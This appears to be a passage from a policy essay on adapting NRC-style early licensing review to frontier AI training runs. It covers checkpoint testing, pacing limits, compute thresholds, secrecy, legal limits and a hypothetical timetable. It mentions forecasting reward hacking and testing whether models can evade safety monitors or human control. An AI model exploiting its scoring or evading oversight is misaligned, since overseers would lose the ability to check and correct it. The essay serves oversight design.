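A developer could use such a test to choose its best checkpoint. A regulator would also need to know whether the finished model will exceed a danger threshold, which a ranking cannot establish. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes a more direct method. It saved a checkpoint every 50,000 steps and gave each one the same short post-training. It then used the results from before step 500,000 to predict how well later checkpoints would use tools, and the predictions tracked the measured scores. A regulator could ask for the same tests during a frontier run, although a short, fixed recipe may bring out less of a model's capability than the developer's full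 post-training. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) also tested coding agents directly at nine checkpoints across five stages of pre-training.

Researchers have also made some progress in predicting sudden changes and bad conduct. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), they predicted when an ability would appear in ten new training runs with a design they had not used before, and all ten results fell within the predicted ranges, but no developer could afford ten trial runs of a frontier model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying how models work internally, reports a forecast of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it. Given one case in which the problem later appeared and one in which it did not, the forecast would rank them correctly about 82 percent of the time. That is reliable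 enough for deciding where to look harder, but not for granting a license.

A construction permit, which leaves some questions open, is therefore a better template for early AI review than a design certification. But someone could steal or misuse a half-trained model, so the regulator would have to be satisfied with security and testing during the run as well as with the expected result.

### Plans that keep changing

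The NRC offers a faster review only if the designer doesn't change the design significantly after the early talks. A training plan will rarely stay unchanged that long. Engineers may switch data, fix a fault or try a better algorithm partway through, and a rule that made them ask first would slow down every change, including safety fixes.

A regulator could approve limits instead of a training recipe, and the developer could then change its methods as long as the checkpoints stayed within a forecast range. Pachocki has proposed limits of this kind for the whole industry, based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross these limits until they could monitor models better.

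Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but show how a company could cheat. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, yet it would get an infinitely bad score on any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones are possible. Larsen and colleagues suggest that technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train a copy of the model to reveal abilities the company had hidden. They still consider a measured limit harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case.

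Comparing companies is also difficult. AI models read text in small pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split a passage into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which makes Anthropic's figures look better. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily create a shared test dataset. A regulator could also avoid the comparison by checking each developer against its own forecast, as Salvador suggested. Either way, the regulator would need people who could follow a training run closely, and the NRC has had trouble keeping enough specialists for much slower work.

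### Criteria that nobody has agreed on

NRC reviewers can check a design against fixed limits, such as the radiation dose allowed at the plant boundary. AI has no similar limits. According to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, developers who publish safety frameworks choose for themselves which abilities would be too dangerous without safeguards and when to test for them.

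Even a company applying its own criterion can struggle to say whether a model has met it. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the company told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before said that the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both statements can be true because one is about a model and the other is about the company's overall direction. A regulator would have to decide in advance which kind of assessment triggers a duty.

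The NRC had no suitable containment rule for gas-cooled reactors until the Commission settled the principle after early talks with designers. AI developers and a regulator could likewise use early meetings to write criteria for one kind of danger at a time. The NRC's denial of Oklo's application shows the risk of applying without such an agreement.

The NRC was adapting safety principles it already had, but researchers have no comparable account of what makes an AI model safe. Early criteria for AI would therefore be more provisional, and a regulator that committed to them for years could be enforcing mistaken ones.

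### Which runs to review

Several proposals and laws identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Kaplan's paper undermines the most common American threshold, 10^26 operations. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes post-training and that in many cases the total was considerably lower.

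Salvador's scheme would normally have exempted those models, and so would President Biden's revoked order. Another LessWrong user replied to backslashN that Anthropic's best models may have used more. If so, a threshold of 10^26 would cover the best models but miss those just below them, which may be nearly as dangerous. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would cover more of them. Lowering the threshold would only help temporarily, though, while algorithms keep improving. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), models trained with similar amounts of computing power also differ widely after post-training.

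Kaplan would track three other things, Faisal reports:

- a capability score taken after post-training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

These are closer to the danger, but nobody can measure the first two for a model that does not exist yet. A regulator could instead test the developer's previous model and require any company whose last model passed a set score to submit its next training plan, whatever computing power it planned to use. That would still miss a newcomer whose first frontier model was a surprise, so a computing threshold would remain useful as a backup.

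### Trade secrets

Reactor designers give the NRC confidential data and a second version for the public with that data removed. AI developers have more to fear from a leak, because a rival could apply a new training method within weeks, while a company that stole a reactor design would still have to license and build it.

Even a small disclosure can help a developer's competitors. Pachocki acknowledges in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that publishing OpenAI's loss figures shows rivals more clearly where the company stands. When METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI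 developers."

Some of this secrecy serves safety, since a published method could help a less careful developer catch up. A regulator could see the full evidence under a duty of confidentiality, as the NRC does, and US freedom of information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets. But the public would be less able to check the regulator's work, because many meetings about a training run would have to be closed. A regulator could adopt a useful safeguard from METR's arrangement, which let METR say publicly that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence.

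### Legal limits on a license

A US regulator would also face a constitutional problem that the NRC does not. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat some AI work as speech under the First Amendment. Training algorithms are probably protected because engineers write and discuss them. Weights probably are not, because they instruct a machine and people do not use them to exchange ideas. The Supreme Court has not ruled on algorithms or weights.

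A license to release a model could then count as a "prior restraint," a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. Courts accept such licenses if the agency has clear standards and decides promptly, the applicant can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. The last condition would reverse the rule for reactors, where the applicant has to prove that the plant is safe. A regulator that refused a model because nobody could tell whether it was dangerous might lose in court.

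These conditions would not apply if a court found the license neutral about what a model says. Tests for dangerous conduct, such as evading human control, have a fair chance of being found neutral. Tests of whether a model gives instructions for making biological weapons concern the content of speech more directly, so the government would have to show that it had a compelling reason and that the rule was narrowly drawn. Mark and Scher think it could, citing a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban legal training for terrorist groups without proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack on the United States.

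Ordinary administrative law also requires agencies to support their rules with evidence. A court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted its own evidence. An agency that set thresholds for AI training would need research to support each one, and new findings could make that research outdated within months.

The procedure for writing rules may be even harder to fit to AI. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for the White House to review a proposed rule, 30 to 60 days for public comments, and up to 90 more for review of the final version. Together these steps can take about seven or eight months, not counting the time the agency spends drafting the rule and answering comments. If the agency wants to send the same questions to ten or more companies, it also needs approval for the form. Mark and Scher say this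 can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268.

Congress could exempt an AI agency from these steps. An agency can also skip public comment for "good cause," but courts read that exception narrowly. Another partial solution is to follow the NRC, whose staff can approve a topical report without writing a regulation. Congress could put a few lasting duties into law and let the AI agency's staff approve test methods one by one. Certifying a model family by regulation would take far too long, judging by NuScale's wait for its rule.

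### An illustration: a five-month training run

In a hypothetical timetable, a developer starts pre-training on January 1, 2027, finishes at the end of March, and spends April and May on post-training. The regulator works at the NRC's documented pace, taking 20 months to review a topical report, as the NRC did for Kairos, and up to four months to review a white paper.

| Date | What the developer does | What the regulator can settle |
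|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Files its security plan and test methods | Nothing yet; the 20-month review begins |
| September 2026 | Sends a draft training plan | Comments by January, none of them binding |
| January 2027 | Starts pre-training | Security, checkpoint dates, and which results would pause the run |
| End of January, February and March | Tests a checkpoint each month | Whether results match the forecast and security is still strong enough |
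| April and May | Post-trains the model | Whether dangerous abilities or bad conduct have appeared so far |
| June 2027 | Finishes the model and its safety case | What the model can do and how well its safeguards work |
| September 2028 | Has probably moved on to newer models | Any test method filed on the first day of training |

If the developer files a test method when training starts, the regulator's answer comes 15 months after training ends. To get the answer in time, the developer would have to file in May 2025, nine months before the sudden change in OpenAI's loss trend. The regulator would then be approving a test for a model much stronger than any it had seen. Halving the review time to ten months would not be enough, because the review would still take twice as long as the run.

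The regulator therefore has to approve in advance only what is unlikely to change. It can approve the security plan, the test dates, who may use a checkpoint, and how the developer will report anything unexpected. It can also approve a general testing method and leave the specific questions for later. Several runs can then rely on the same approvals.

The regulator has to decide within days at each checkpoint. Pausing training for a week after each of three monthly checkpoints and twice more during post-training would lengthen the run by five weeks, or almost a quarter, and may leave expensive chips idle. If training continues during the review, the developer loses no time, but the regulator is judging a model that has already changed. A sensible compromise would be to continue training unless a result falls outside the forecast range. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a leading developer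 can tolerate a pause of this length, at least when it chooses the timing.

Reviewers can answer some questions only once the model is finished. Post-training can raise a model's abilities sharply, as it did for o3, and testers cannot judge safeguards that the developer has not added yet. Early review could make the final tests quicker by settling how to run them, but it could not replace them.

### Voluntary talks and compulsory decisions

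A voluntary version could start without a new law. The developer would invite the regulator or an outside evaluator to comment on its training plan, and either side could change the arrangement as methods improved. Anthropic has already announced part of this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much AI research the AI does.

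A voluntary system is weak because the company can set the terms. It may leave out its most worrying project, remove the best evidence from a report, or ignore the advice. Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki's proposal for common limits does not name anyone to judge whether a developer has kept its promise.

Early engagement with the NRC is voluntary too, but it precedes a decision on a license the company needs. A reactor designer listens to the staff because they can later recommend refusing the application. Early talks with AI companies would have much less influence if no such decision followed. If the regulator could refuse approval, though, companies might come to see the talks as compulsory in practice, much as GAO found at the NRC.

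A fully compulsory version would require permission to start training and again to continue at each checkpoint. This would give the regulator real power when a run went wrong, but it would also require an act of Congress, since Mark and Scher doubt that existing emergency powers reach far beyond collecting information. Officials would have to make their first decision when they knew least about the model, and political leaders could press them to favor some companies, a fear critics also have about the NRC.

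A company waiting for permission to train a larger model may keep discovering better methods and save them up, so its next model could improve in one large jump once the regulator lets it proceed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Kaplan's related concern that limiting pre-training alone could push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

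The NRC's approach suggests a middle course, in which early talks about test methods are voluntary and a later decision is compulsory. That decision should probably come before the developer's staff start using the finished model widely, rather than at public release. Faisal reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers wait a set number of days after training before using a frontier-advancing model for their own AI research. A regulator could run the final tests in those days, but only if it had agreed on them with the developer before training ended. A few duties, including notice of the run and an approved security plan, would have to be compulsory from the start because the model could be stolen before the final tests.
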